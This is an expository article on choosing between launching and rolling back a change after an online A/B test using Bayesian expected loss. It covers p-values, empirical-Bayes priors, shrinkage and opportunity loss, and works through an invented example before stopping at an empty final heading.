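# Choosing between launch and roll-back by expected loss in online controlled experiments

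## The decision at the end of an online experiment

An online controlled experiment, or A/B test, randomly assigns users of a website, app or other digital service to either the existing version or a changed one, and compares how the two groups behave. Amazon, eBay, Google, Microsoft and Netflix rely on such experiments, and large firms run thousands to tens of thousands of them a year, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) textbook on the subject. At the end of each experiment, the company either launches the change, giving it to all users, or rolls it back, returning all users to the existing version. It has to choose without knowing the change's true effect, because the experiment yields only an estimate.

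Bayesian decision theory is one way to choose between launch and roll-back. It combines a probability distribution over the true effect with the loss from each possible outcome, and picks the action with the lower expected loss. Significance testing is more common, and the two methods can lead to different decisions from the same data.

Roll-back here always means the step at the end of a test. Engineers also use the word for undoing a full launch weeks or months later, which is a different decision. At the end of a test, the old version is still running and many users have never left it. After a full launch, everyone has the change, the old code may be gone, and there is no control group for measuring the change's effect unless the company kept one on purpose.

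A company could in principle avoid a single final choice by running both versions and gradually shifting users towards the better one. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (Goldberg and Johndrow, 2017) reports that this was usually impractical at eBay because tests often needed several weeks. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) describes the same difficulty in Amazon's supply chain, where a new way of buying inventory takes weeks to affect revenue.

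### The estimate and its standard error

Software assigns each user at random to the treatment group, which gets the change, or to the control group, which does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the change, so any difference between them comes either from the change or from chance. The company compares the groups on a metric, such as revenue per user or conversion (the share of users who buy). The treatment effect is the true average difference the change makes to that metric. The lift is the treatment effect as a percentage of the control value.

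The estimate of the effect is simply the treatment group's average minus the control group's. Its standard error measures how far chance typically throws the estimate off. Jeunen (2025), in *t-Testing the Waters*, gives the usual formula, with $s^2$ for the variance of the metric across users and $n$ for the number of users in each group:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_T^2}{n_T}+\frac{s_C^2}{n_C}}$$

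Dividing the estimate by the control average gives the observed lift. When the two averages are close, dividing the estimate's standard error by the control average gives a good approximation of the lift's standard error.

An invented experiment has an observed lift of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.50, both in percentage points of lift. These numbers would arise if each group had 1.52 million users, and 76,000 users in the control group and 76,456 in the treatment group bought something, giving conversion rates of 5.00% and 5.03%. The only evidence for the change is the 456 extra buyers, and chance alone typically moves the difference by about 380. A 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.38 to 1.58.

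That interval assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution, which is usually true in large samples. Jeunen tested this assumption on data from about two million users of one application. For each metric, he drew 5,000 pairs of random groups with no difference in treatment and checked whether the resulting p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. For most of the 50 kinds of user event, he found no evidence of a problem. Several failed the check even with about a million users per group, so a large sample does not guarantee a normal distribution for estimates of rare or very skewed behaviour.

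### The usual test and its p-value

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) contains a plain statement of the conventional approach. The null hypothesis is that the lift is zero or less, a launch amounts to rejecting it, and the error to guard against is launching a feature that does not improve the metric. The team computes a one-sided p-value and launches if it falls below a threshold, typically 0.05. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the example gives

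$$p = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.60}{0.50}\right)=1-\Phi(1.2)=0.115$$

So a team with a 0.05 rule would not launch. It would have needed an observed lift of at least 0.82.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the change as the one observed, if the true lift is zero and every other assumption of the statistical model holds. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress the last condition. A p-value may be small because the change has a real effect, but also because the protocol was broken or the analyst selected the result for its small p-value. An analyst who checks the results every day and stops at the first favourable one also breaks that condition.

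The calculation of the p-value assumes that the change has no effect, so 0.115 does not mean there is an 11.5% chance that this is true. A p-value above 0.05 also does not show that there is no effect. In the example, a true lift of 1.20 fits the data as well as a true lift of zero, since both are 0.60 away from the estimate.

People with statistical training often misinterpret p-values. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians, and found misreadings in every group. One common mistake was to take the p-value for the probability of a hypothesis. The studies differ too much to yield an overall error rate, and some of the questionnaires contained mistakes, but the pattern goes back decades. Sellers of testing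 tools have added to the confusion in online experimentation, as Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) point out in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*.

A team that reads the p-value correctly still does not know whether to launch. An observed lift of 6.0 with a standard error of 5.0 gives p = 0.115, and so does a lift of 0.006 with a standard error of 0.005, yet a large part of the company's revenue is at stake in the first case and almost none in the second. The p-value also does not reflect the results of earlier experiments on the same product.

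Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed this kind of test, meant the threshold as a rule of behaviour with a long-run guarantee. A team that always follows it will launch no more than 5% of the changes that have no true effect. This holds whatever anyone believed beforehand, which is useful when colleagues cannot agree on their beliefs. But nobody derived the 5% from the losses caused by launching a bad change or discarding a good one, and those losses are what matter to a business. Goldberg and Johndrow write that eBay's aim is to maximise revenue, and that validating a scientific hypothesis is at best a means to that. Ng and Imbens report that Amazon's supply chain teams moved away from p-values, towards confidence intervals and then Bayesian probabilities, but often still struggled to decide, because a probability is not enough to make a decision without a loss attached.

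### Prior, posterior and loss

In a Bayesian analysis, the prior is the probability distribution over the treatment effect before anyone uses the experiment's data. Companies can estimate it from past experiments. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give the posterior distribution, weighting each possible effect by its prior probability and by how well it predicts the data. Unlike a p-value, the posterior gives the probability that the lift is positive, but that probability depends on the prior.

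The company can take one of two actions, launch or roll-back. A loss function assigns each pair of an action and a true effect a number that measures how bad the action is if that is the effect. In Goldberg and Johndrow's version, launching a change with a true lift of 0.3 has a loss of −0.3, which is a gain, launching one with a lift of −0.3 has a loss of 0.3, and not launching has a loss of zero. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considers a different loss function, which is 0 for every correct decision and 1 for every wrong one. That is natural for a hypothesis test but odd for a business, because a launch that costs 0.01% of revenue counts as heavily as one that costs 5%.

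The expected loss of an action is its loss averaged over the posterior. If $a$ is the action, $\theta$ the true treatment effect, $x$ the data, $L$ the loss function and $p(\theta\mid x)$ the posterior, then

$$\rho(a\mid x)=\int L(a,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta$$

The expected loss of an action is its average loss across every effect the change might have, weighted by how probable each effect is after the experiment. The company calculates this for launching and for rolling back, then takes the action with the smaller expected loss.

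### Three quantities called "risk"

Ng and Imbens call $\rho$ the "expected risk", while Goldberg and Johndrow use "risk" and "Bayes risk" for different quantities. A deliberately simple example helps distinguish them. The standard error is still 0.50, but the true lift can only be +0.50 or −0.50, and the loss function is Goldberg and Johndrow's.

A decision rule is a policy, fixed before the experiment, that specifies what to do for every possible result. Its frequentist risk is the loss averaged over repeated samples while the true effect stays fixed. If the true lift is +0.50, a team using the 0.05 rule would launch in only 26% of repetitions of the experiment, for a risk of −0.130. A team that launches whenever the observed lift is positive would launch in 84% of them.

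| Rule | Launches if lift is +0.50 | Risk at +0.50 | Launches if lift is −0.50 | Risk at −0.50 | Bayes risk, equal prior weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch if p < 0.05 | 26% | −0.130 | 0.4% | +0.002 | −0.064 |
| Launch if observed lift > 0 | 84% | −0.421 | 16% | +0.079 | −0.171 |

The 0.05 rule is better if the change is harmful and the more permissive rule is better if it is beneficial, but the team does not know which it is. The team can still compare the rules by their Bayes risk, which averages the frequentist risk over the prior. With equal prior weights on the two lifts, the more permissive rule has a much lower Bayes risk. The 0.05 rule would have the lower Bayes risk only if about 79% or more of changes were of the harmful kind.

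The posterior expected loss $\rho$ is calculated from the data the team observed, without averaging over repeated samples. An observed lift of 0.60 is about 11 times as probable if the true lift is +0.50 as if it is −0.50. If the two lifts have equal prior probabilities, their posterior probabilities are therefore 92% and 8%, and launching has an expected loss of −0.42, compared with zero for rolling back.

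The two Bayesian quantities nevertheless lead to the same policy. Bayes risk is an average over effects and over data sets, and one can take that average in either order. Taking the data sets last, and writing $\delta(x)$ for the action that a rule prescribes for data $x$, and $m(x)$ for the overall probability density of those data, gives

$$\text{Bayes risk}=\int \rho\big(\delta(x)\mid x\big)\,m(x)\,dx$$

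The weights $m(x)$ are never negative and do not depend on the rule, and the team's action on one data set does not affect its loss on another. So picking the action with the smallest $\rho$ for each data set minimizes every term of the sum, and therefore the total. In the crude case, launching has the lower expected loss at every positive observed lift, and rolling back does at every negative one. This is the rule in the table's second row, and no other rule can bring the Bayes risk below −0.171 with those prior weights.

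An experimenter can compare the posterior expected losses of launching and rolling back for the data at hand, and does not have to search through all possible rules to minimize the Bayes risk. This holds only if the Bayes risk is finite and is calculated with the same prior as the expected losses. The result does not show how well the rule does when the prior is wrong.

### Wald, Schlaifer and Raiffa

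The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the framework. According to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' entry *Abraham Wald* (2008), his 1939 paper treated estimation and hypothesis testing as cases of one general decision problem and introduced the risk function and the "weight function", now called the loss function. This work culminated in his 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*. Howard Raiffa, who taught Wald's theory at Columbia University after Wald's death, told Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, that Wald used Bayesian rules as a mathematical device for eliminating rules that some other rule always matched or beat. Wald's priors did not express anyone's beliefs. Robert Schlaifer, a classical historian whom Harvard Business School asked to teach statistics, brought decision theory into business. He read Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, but not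 Wald, decided that they had missed the businessman's main problem, and worked out a Bayesian decision theory of his own. Wilson (1961), in *Subjectivist Statistics for the Current Crisis*, a review for psychologists, found Schlaifer's textbook, *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions* (1959), very different in form and concept from the methods psychologists knew. Raiffa joined Schlaifer at Harvard, tutored him in mathematics, and published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* with him in 1961. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, describes their standard problem in four steps: choose an experiment, see the sample, choose an act, and learn the true value. An online experiment follows the same sequence, but the company seldom learns the true value.

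## Building the posterior from the experiment and its predecessors

Suppose the company in the invented example has learned from past experiments that true lifts on its product average −0.10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.40. If those lifts follow a normal distribution, 40% of changes help, and only 4% have a true lift of 0.60 or more. An observed lift of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.50 is therefore probably due in part to luck.

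### Combining a normal prior with a normal estimate

Let $m_0$ and $\tau_0$ be the prior mean and standard deviation, $x$ the observed lift and $\sigma$ its standard error. The prior is $\theta\sim N(m_0,\tau_0^2)$ and the estimate is $x\mid\theta\sim N(\theta,\sigma^2)$. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two densities:

$$p(\theta\mid x)\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-m_0)^2}{2\tau_0^2}-\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

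The exponent is quadratic in $\theta$, so the posterior is normal too. Collecting the terms in $\theta^2$ and $\theta$ and completing the square gives its standard deviation $\tau_1$ and mean $m_1$:

$$\frac{1}{\tau_1^2}=\frac{1}{\tau_0^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2},\qquad m_1=\tau_1^2\left(\frac{m_0}{\tau_0^2}+\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Statisticians call the inverse of a variance its precision. The two precisions add up, and the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, weighted by precision. In the example the prior has a precision of $1/0.40^2=6.25$ and the estimate one of $1/0.50^2=4$, so

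$$m_1=\frac{6.25\times(-0.10)+4\times0.60}{10.25}=0.173,\qquad \tau_1=\frac{1}{\sqrt{10.25}}=0.312$$

The estimate gets only 39% of the weight because its standard error is larger than the spread of true lifts. The posterior mean is therefore pulled towards the prior mean, an effect called shrinkage. The posterior probability that the lift is positive is 71%. With four times as many users, the standard error would be 0.25, and the same observed lift would give a posterior mean of 0.403.

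Some teams avoid choosing a prior by using a flat one, which treats every possible lift as equally plausible. A flat prior has a precision of zero, so the posterior has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.50. The probability of a positive lift is then 88.5%, which is one minus the one-sided p-value, and the 95% interval is the same as the confidence interval. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026) point out in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* that using a flat prior is numerically the same as running an ordinary z-test.

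Flat priors are still common. Spotify's engineers write in *Why Spotify Is Not Using Bayesian A/B Testing* (2026) that almost every platform with Bayesian tests uses one by default. In *Straightforward Bayesian A/B testing with Dirichlet posteriors*, Hayden and Armitage (2025) use a uniform prior throughout at the car marketplace Autotrader, though they remark that building a prior from the company's historical data would be trivial. Taken literally, a flat prior on the lift makes a 60% improvement as plausible as a 0.6% one, which nobody who has run many experiments believes.

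### A prior from past experiments

Deng (2015), in *Objective Bayesian Two Sample Hypothesis Testing for Online Controlled Experiments*, learned a prior from thousands of experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing. This approach, in which past data supply the prior, is known as empirical Bayes. Ng and Imbens use a version that handles several metrics at once. For past experiment $i$, let $\theta_i$ be the list of true effects on the metrics and $x_i$ the list of estimates. Their model has three layers:

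$$\mu\sim N(0,\infty),\qquad \theta_i\mid\mu\sim N(\mu,\Gamma),\qquad x_i\mid\theta_i\sim N(\theta_i,\Sigma_i)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect of changes of this kind, about which the model assumes nothing in advance. The covariance matrix $\Gamma$ describes how much true effects vary from one change to another. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ describes the sampling noise in experiment $i$, and Ng and Imbens obtain it by recalculating the estimates on random resamples of the data. With a single metric, $\Gamma$ is the variance of true effects and $\Sigma_i$ is the squared standard error.

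The prior for the next experiment, number $t$, follows in three steps. An estimate $x_i$ differs from $\mu$ for two independent reasons, true variation and noise, so $x_i\mid\mu\sim N(\mu,\Sigma_i+\Gamma)$. Combining all past experiments, each weighted by its precision, gives

$$Q=\sum_{i<t}(\Sigma_i+\Gamma)^{-1},\qquad \nu=\sum_{i<t}(\Sigma_i+\Gamma)^{-1}x_i,\qquad \mu\mid\text{past}\sim N(Q^{-1}\nu,\;Q^{-1})$$

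The next change will differ from $\mu$ by a deviation of its own, with covariance $\Gamma$. Its prior is therefore

$$\theta_t\mid\text{past}\sim N(Q^{-1}\nu,\;\Omega),\qquad \Omega=\Gamma+Q^{-1}$$

Ng and Imbens instead give the variance as $\Omega^{-1}$ and the mean as $\Omega^{-1}Q^{-1}\nu$, which must be a slip. In the running example, this would turn a prior variance of 0.16 into 6.25 and a prior mean of −0.10 into −0.625, and the units would be wrong. Their later formulas for the posterior use $\Omega$ correctly. They also write $\Lambda$ for the precision matrix $Q$, having already used $\Lambda$ for the unrelated trade-off weights between metrics.

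The posterior is the one-metric update with matrices in place of numbers:

$$\Delta=(\Sigma_t^{-1}+\Omega^{-1})^{-1},\qquad m_t=\Delta\left(\Sigma_t^{-1}x_t+\Omega^{-1}Q^{-1}\nu\right)$$

where $m_t$ is the list of posterior means and $\Delta$ their covariance. If past changes that raised revenue also tended to raise inventory costs, the off-diagonal entries of $\Omega$ let the result on one metric inform the other. In the priors that Ng and Imbens recommend, however, the correlations between three metrics are all 0.04 or smaller in size.

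The running example's prior could come from 200 past experiments, each with a standard error of 0.50, whose true lifts have a mean of about −0.10 and a variance of 0.158. Uncertainty about $\mu$ adds $(0.158+0.25)/200=0.002$, which brings the prior variance to 0.160. With an archive this large, nearly all of the prior variance comes from real differences between changes.

Ng and Imbens treat $\Gamma$ as a tuning parameter. They set it to $k\hat\Theta$, where $\hat\Theta$ is the covariance of the past estimates, and consider three values of $k$. At $k=0$, all changes have the same true effect, and the past estimates nearly determine it before the next experiment starts. They reject this value as unreasonable, since all policies differ at least slightly. At $k=\infty$, the prior is flat and the past estimates have no influence. They prefer $k=1$. In their data, the prior standard deviation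 for a metric they call M1 is 0.01 at $k=0$ and 133 at $k=1$.

### The tests at Amazon

Ng and Imbens applied the method to more than 70 real supply chain experiments and found that the rate of significant results rose by 38%. They evidently count a result as significant when its 95% interval excludes zero. Nobody knows the true effects of those policies, so the additional significant results could be discoveries or mistakes.

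The source of the increase is also unclear. With one metric and a normal prior centred on zero, the posterior mean divided by the posterior standard deviation equals the ordinary z-score times the square root of the estimate's weight. That weight is below one, so such a prior can only make results less significant. The priors printed for $k=1$ are at most 0.15 standard deviations from zero, so a result would still need a z-score of at least 1.95, instead of 1.96, to become significant. Correlated noise between metrics might explain part of the increase, but the paper's examples are labelled $k=0$, the setting that Ng and Imbens had just rejected. In one example, a raw estimate of 0.01, with an interval from −12 to 12, became −15, with an interval from −21 to −9, because related policies had done badly. In another, a raw estimate of 145 became 3.

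In a second test, they randomly shuffled the treatment labels in 20 experiments, which makes every true effect zero. They then measured the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true effect.

| Metric | Error with prior, k = 1 | Error with flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 20 | 16,800 |
| M2 | 9,651 | 690,919 |
| M3 | 0.00005 | 0.0007 |

These are large gains, but a true effect of zero favours shrinkage towards something near zero. A method that ignored the data and always answered "zero" would have had no error at all. The cost of shrinkage appears only when a change is unusual. With $B$ for the estimate's weight, the mean squared error of the posterior mean at a true lift $\theta$ is

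$$B^2\sigma^2+(1-B)^2(\theta-m_0)^2$$

In the running example, the shrunk estimate has a mean squared error of 0.042 when the true lift is zero, against 0.25 for the raw estimate. When the true lift is 1.00, its error is 0.49, about twice that of the raw estimate. Shrinkage gives the lower error for true lifts between −0.86 and 0.66, a range that contains 94% of changes if the prior is right. It therefore reduces error on average, but a shuffled experiment cannot show this trade-off because it never includes the other 6% of changes.

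The size of the improvement is also puzzling. For M1, an error of 16,800 implies a typical standard error of about 130, close to the printed prior standard deviation of 133. If all 20 experiments were that noisy, the estimate would get about half the weight and the error would fall only to about 4,400. It fell to 20, which suggests that a few very noisy experiments dominated the average or that the prior in this test was much tighter than the printed one.

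### Separating true variation from noise

Setting $k=1$ makes the prior too wide, so it shrinks estimates too little, and no amount of data corrects this. The covariance $\hat\Theta$ includes sampling noise because it measures the variation in past estimates, not in the true lifts. In the invented archive, the true lifts have a variance of 0.158 and sampling noise adds 0.25, so the estimates have a variance of $0.158+0.25=0.408$. Ng and Imbens also measure the spread around zero instead of around the average, which adds another 0.01.

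| Prior from the same 200 experiments | Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.035 | −0.097 | 0.035 |
| True variance only | 0.400 | 0.173 | 0.312 |
| k = 1 | 0.649 | 0.339 | 0.396 |
| k = ∞ (flat) | infinite | 0.600 | 0.500 |

With $k=1$, the posterior mean is almost twice what it should be. Burson and Kessler (2026), in *Robust Estimation of Prior Parameters in Normal-Normal Empirical Bayes*, who also work at Amazon, describe the standard remedy. For one metric, with $\gamma$ for the variance of true effects, each past estimate has variance $\gamma+\sigma_i^2$. The company chooses the $\mu$ and $\gamma\ge0$ that make the past estimates most probable, by maximising

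$$-\frac12\sum_i\left[\log(\gamma+\sigma_i^2)+\frac{(x_i-\mu)^2}{\gamma+\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

If all standard errors are equal, this amounts to subtracting the noise, which gives $0.408-0.25=0.158$. In large archives the method finds the right mean and variance even if the true effects are not normally distributed.

A few extreme results can dominate this estimate of $\gamma$, because each result's influence grows with the square of its distance from the mean. When Burson and Kessler simulated 1,000 tests with a true standard deviation of 1 and replaced five of the results with the value 50, the estimated variance rose more than tenfold. At Amazon, the estimated prior standard deviation for one metric jumped from 0.021% in the first half of 2025 to 0.900% in the second. With a prior that wide, a few extreme results can remove almost all the shrinkage from every other test.

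Their remedy reduces the weight of any result more than 15 standard deviations from what the model predicts. This affected fewer than 0.1% of tests and kept the same metric's prior standard deviation between 0.016% and 0.026% over three years. These extreme results may come from broken randomisation or from a real breakthrough, and Burson and Kessler acknowledge that a large platform often cannot tell which. If the results are real, reducing their weight makes the model underestimate how often big effects occur.

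### Spikes at zero and heavy tails

A normal prior keeps the same fraction of every deviation from its mean, 39% in the running example, whether the observed lift is 0.1 or 10. That is a poor fit if most changes do almost nothing and a few do a lot. Deng's prior allows for this by mixing two cases. With probability $1-p$ the true effect is exactly zero, and with probability $p$ it comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $V$. Writing $N(x;0,v)$ for the normal density at $x$ with mean zero and variance $v$, the probability that the change has an effect, given the data, is

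$$w(x)=\frac{p\,N(x;0,V^2+\sigma^2)}{p\,N(x;0,V^2+\sigma^2)+(1-p)\,N(x;0,\sigma^2)}$$

and the posterior mean is $w(x)\,\frac{V^2}{V^2+\sigma^2}\,x$. A small estimate is easy to explain as noise around zero, so $w$ is small and shrinkage strong. For a large estimate $w$ approaches one, and only the ordinary normal shrinkage is left.

Heavy-tailed priors, such as Student's t-distribution, barely shrink very large estimates. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, compare a t prior with a normal one using values close to those for Bing, where a typical standard error is 0.0224 percentage points. With the t prior, an observed lift of 0.054 has a posterior mean of only 0.010, but one of 0.081 has a posterior mean of 0.050. A normal prior with roughly the same mean and variance as the Bing data would give 0.021 and 0.031, so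 it shrinks the smaller lift too little and the larger one too much. Azevedo and colleagues cite evidence of heavy tails from Bing, Facebook and eBay, and recommend that a company check how heavy the tails are in its own data before building anything more elaborate.

The t prior has no simple formula for the posterior, which makes it harder to run and explain. Pananos (2026), in *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing*, proposes a mixture of several normal distributions instead. The platform does one normal update for each component and averages the results, weighting each component by how probable it is given the data. Pananos starts from Datadog's default prior, which is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5% lift. Under this prior, the true lift falls beyond ±20% in about one in 16,000 experiments, but he sees estimates of around that size too often for noise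 alone to explain them. In his simulation, a mixture of four normals shrank estimates in much the same pattern as a t prior.

But he fits the mixture to z-scores, which ties the prior's width to the standard error, so an experiment with more users gets a narrower prior for its effect. That makes sense only if teams run larger experiments when they expect smaller effects. A mixture can also miss part of the tail. *Empirical Bayes for Large-scale Randomized Experiments* (2020) reports that, in Amazon data, a fitted mixture of three normals shrank estimates more than a more flexible method that found heavier tails.

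### Hybrid shrinkage

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, wanted heavy tails and a simple formula at once. The winner's curse is the tendency of launched changes to have overestimated effects, since teams launch those that got lucky. Mudd and colleagues, at Meta, give each experiment its own prior variance, $\lambda_i\tau_0^2$, where $\tau_0^2$ comes from past experiments and $\lambda_i$ is a local factor. A longer version of the paper, by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), explains how to set that factor without simulation. It puts $\lambda_i$ at its most probable value, using the observed effect in place of the unknown true one, so the prior variance becomes

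$$\lambda_i\tau_0^2=\frac{(x_i-m_0)^2+\tau_0^2}{4}$$

Estimates further from the prior mean get a wider prior and are shrunk less. The comparison below uses a standard error of 0.50 and priors centred on zero. The normal and spike priors have a variance of 0.16, and the hybrid method sets $\tau_0^2$ to 0.16.

| Prior | Posterior mean if observed lift is 0.60 | Posterior mean if observed lift is 2.50 |
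|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 70% exactly zero, 30% normal | 0.12 | 1.70 |
| Hybrid | 0.21 | 2.16 |

The hybrid method shrinks observed lifts below 0.69 more than the normal prior does, and those above 0.69 less. But it uses the estimate twice, as data and to set the prior, so it shrinks a huge lift caused by a logging error as little as it would a real one.

Mudd and colleagues tested hybrid shrinkage on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, using the second result as a stand-in for the truth. The mean absolute error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for the raw estimate, 1.121 with an ordinary normal prior and 1.012 with hybrid shrinkage. Coverage of the 90% intervals was 92%, 91% and 91%, respectively. These repeated experiments are better evidence than tests with shuffled labels, because the changes were real and some of them had effects. The second results also contain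 noise, so even a perfect estimate would have shown some error. In the simulations, the ordinary normal prior did best when it was correct, but with very heavy tails it did worse than no prior. Hybrid shrinkage beat the raw estimate in every simulated setting.

A correct prior also removes the need to adjust for the winner's curse. Mudd and colleagues show that if each experiment tests a different change, selecting only the experiments that passed a launch threshold doesn't alter their posteriors, because each posterior already conditions on the estimate used for selection. An adjustment is necessary if a company tests one change many times and looks only at the successful runs. Kessler's *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024) found in simulations that Bayesian estimates generally beat raw ones, even under some incorrect priors.

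### When the archive misleads

All of these methods assume that the next change resembles the past ones. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) warns that experiments often do not share a distribution. The archive may also be an inaccurate picture of past changes.

The most obvious danger is estimating the prior only from winning experiments. Suppose the team in the running example had kept only experiments with p < 0.05, about 7% of the total. Their average observed lift would be 1.11, although their average true lift is 0.37 and the average over all changes is −0.10. If the team used 1.11 as the prior mean and kept the same prior standard deviation, the prior would raise an observed lift of 0.60 to a posterior mean of 0.91.

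Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated archives of 10 to 500 experiments with ten metrics each. In 70% of experiments the change had no effect on any metric, and in the rest it affected all ten. They fitted Deng's mixture to each archive, used it in a sequential test, and counted how often the test detected an effect on at least one metric when the change had none. With the correct prior, this happened about 7% of the time. Representative archives came close to that rate with 30 to 50 experiments. Archives containing only significant positive results led to a rate of about 20%, whatever their size, because nearly every change in them appeared to have an effect.

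Pooling experiments from different programmes causes a similar problem. When Schultzberg and Frånberg mixed the archive with one from a programme in which 80% of changes had effects, typically twice as large, the error rate stayed near 10%, and more data did not reduce it. They expect mixing metrics to cause problems too, though they did not simulate that case separately. A single prior for all metrics shrinks estimates too much where effects are usually large and too little where they are usually small.

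They say about 200 past experiments per experimentation programme are needed for the estimates of $p$ and $V$ to stabilise. This figure is rough because the archive sizes they list jump from 100 to 500. Extra metrics do not make up for missing experiments, because results within one experiment are correlated.

Schultzberg and Frånberg also write that the gain in accuracy from shrinkage is more robust than the error rates, but their results are mixed. In a separate simulation with a true effect of 0.20, the mean squared error was 0.0027 with the correct prior, 0.0045 with the winners-only prior and 0.0104 with the pooled prior. It was about 0.006 for a conventional sequential test with no prior. The methods stopped at different times, so the priors do not explain the whole difference. A normal prior that used no archive gave an error of 0.0030, nearly as low as with the correct mixture, although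 its standard deviation happened to match the true effect. Schultzberg and Frånberg advise programmes with too few past experiments against fitting a prior to the archive.

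## Comparing the expected losses of launching and rolling back

The posterior in the running example has a mean of 0.173 and a standard deviation of 0.312, so the change probably helps, but there is a 29% chance that it does harm. Whether to launch depends on how much the company values gains and minds harm, and on what a launch costs. The simplest assumption is that losses are linear. A lift of 0.4 is then worth twice as much as a lift of 0.2, and a lift of −0.2 loses as much as a lift of 0.2 gains.

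### The linear launch rule

Let $c$ be the launch cost, in percentage points of lift. Launching a change with true lift $\theta$ has a loss of $c-\theta$, and rolling back has a loss of zero. Averaging over the posterior gives

$$\rho(\text{launch}\mid x)=\int (c-\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta=c-m_1,\qquad \rho(\text{roll-back}\mid x)=0$$

So the company should launch if the posterior mean exceeds the launch cost, $m_1>c$. If rolling back also costs something, such as the work of removing the new code, then $c$ is the net launch cost, the cost of launching minus the cost of rolling back. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) reach the same rule for experiments at Netflix in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (2023) also gives roll-back a payoff of zero, but subtracts the cost of running the experiment. That cost matters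 when a company plans an experiment, but it doesn't affect the choice between launch and roll-back, because the company has already spent the money by then.

To express a cost in points of lift, the company needs to know what a point is worth. If purchases earn it a margin of $100 million a year, a lift of 0.20% is worth $200,000 a year, so a change that needs $200,000 of maintenance a year has a launch cost of 0.20. A one-off cost of $200,000 for a change that will last two years comes to 0.10. Real costs are rarely this clear. Sudijono and colleagues point out that launched changes make a platform more complex, labour in joint projects is hard to price, and converting a metric into dollars often relies on a noisy model.

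The rule does not depend on the posterior standard deviation because, with a linear loss, possible lifts above the mean exactly offset those below it, however widely they are spread. If launching has no cost, a posterior mean of 0.173 justifies it whether the standard deviation is 0.05 or 1.00.

Noise has already affected the decision by shrinking the posterior mean. If the standard error had been 1.00 instead of 0.50, the same observed lift of 0.60 would have given a posterior mean of −0.003, and the company would roll back. Penalising the result again for its uncertainty would count the same noise twice, unless the company gives more weight to harm than to an equal gain, in which case the loss is no longer linear.

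### Opportunity loss

Many testing tools instead report the expected opportunity loss of each action. With no launch cost, launching is a mistake only if the true lift $\theta$ is negative, in which case the opportunity loss is $-\theta$, and rolling back is a mistake only if $\theta$ is positive, in which case the opportunity loss is $\theta$.

For a normal posterior, both averages have simple formulas. Write $\theta=m_1+\tau_1 z$, where $z$ has a standard normal distribution with density $\phi$. The lift is negative when $z<-m_1/\tau_1$, so the expected opportunity loss of launching is

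$$-\int_{-\infty}^{-m_1/\tau_1}(m_1+\tau_1 z)\,\phi(z)\,dz=\tau_1\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m_1}{\tau_1}\right)-m_1\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m_1}{\tau_1}\right)$$

The first term on the right appears because the integral of $z\phi(z)$ is $-\phi(z)$. The same steps for positive lifts give the expected opportunity loss of rolling back:

$$\tau_1\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m_1}{\tau_1}\right)+m_1\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1}{\tau_1}\right)$$

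In the example $m_1/\tau_1=0.554$, and the formulas give 0.057 for launching and 0.230 for rolling back. With a launch cost, $m_1-c$ replaces $m_1$ throughout.

The two expected losses differ by 0.173, the posterior mean. Subtracting the first formula from the second gives $m_1\left[\Phi(m_1/\tau_1)+\Phi(-m_1/\tau_1)\right]$, which equals $m_1$ because the bracket equals one. The difference equals the posterior mean for other posteriors too, because for any value of $\theta$ the opportunity loss of rolling back minus that of launching is $\theta$. Comparing expected opportunity losses therefore always leads to the same choice as comparing average payoffs.

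Unlike their difference, the sizes of the opportunity losses depend on how uncertain the lift is. A posterior with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.00 would give losses of 0.318 for launching and 0.491 for rolling back. The difference would still be 0.173, so the company should still launch, but the choice would be much riskier. The smaller loss is the average amount the company would gain by learning the true lift before it decides, so it is an upper limit on the value of more data. In the original example, that limit is 0.057 without a launch cost. With a launch cost of 0.20, the opportunity losses are 0.138 for launching and 0.112 for rolling back, so the company should roll back. It could also gain up to about twice as much from more data, because the decision is closer.

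### Two ways to count the launch cost

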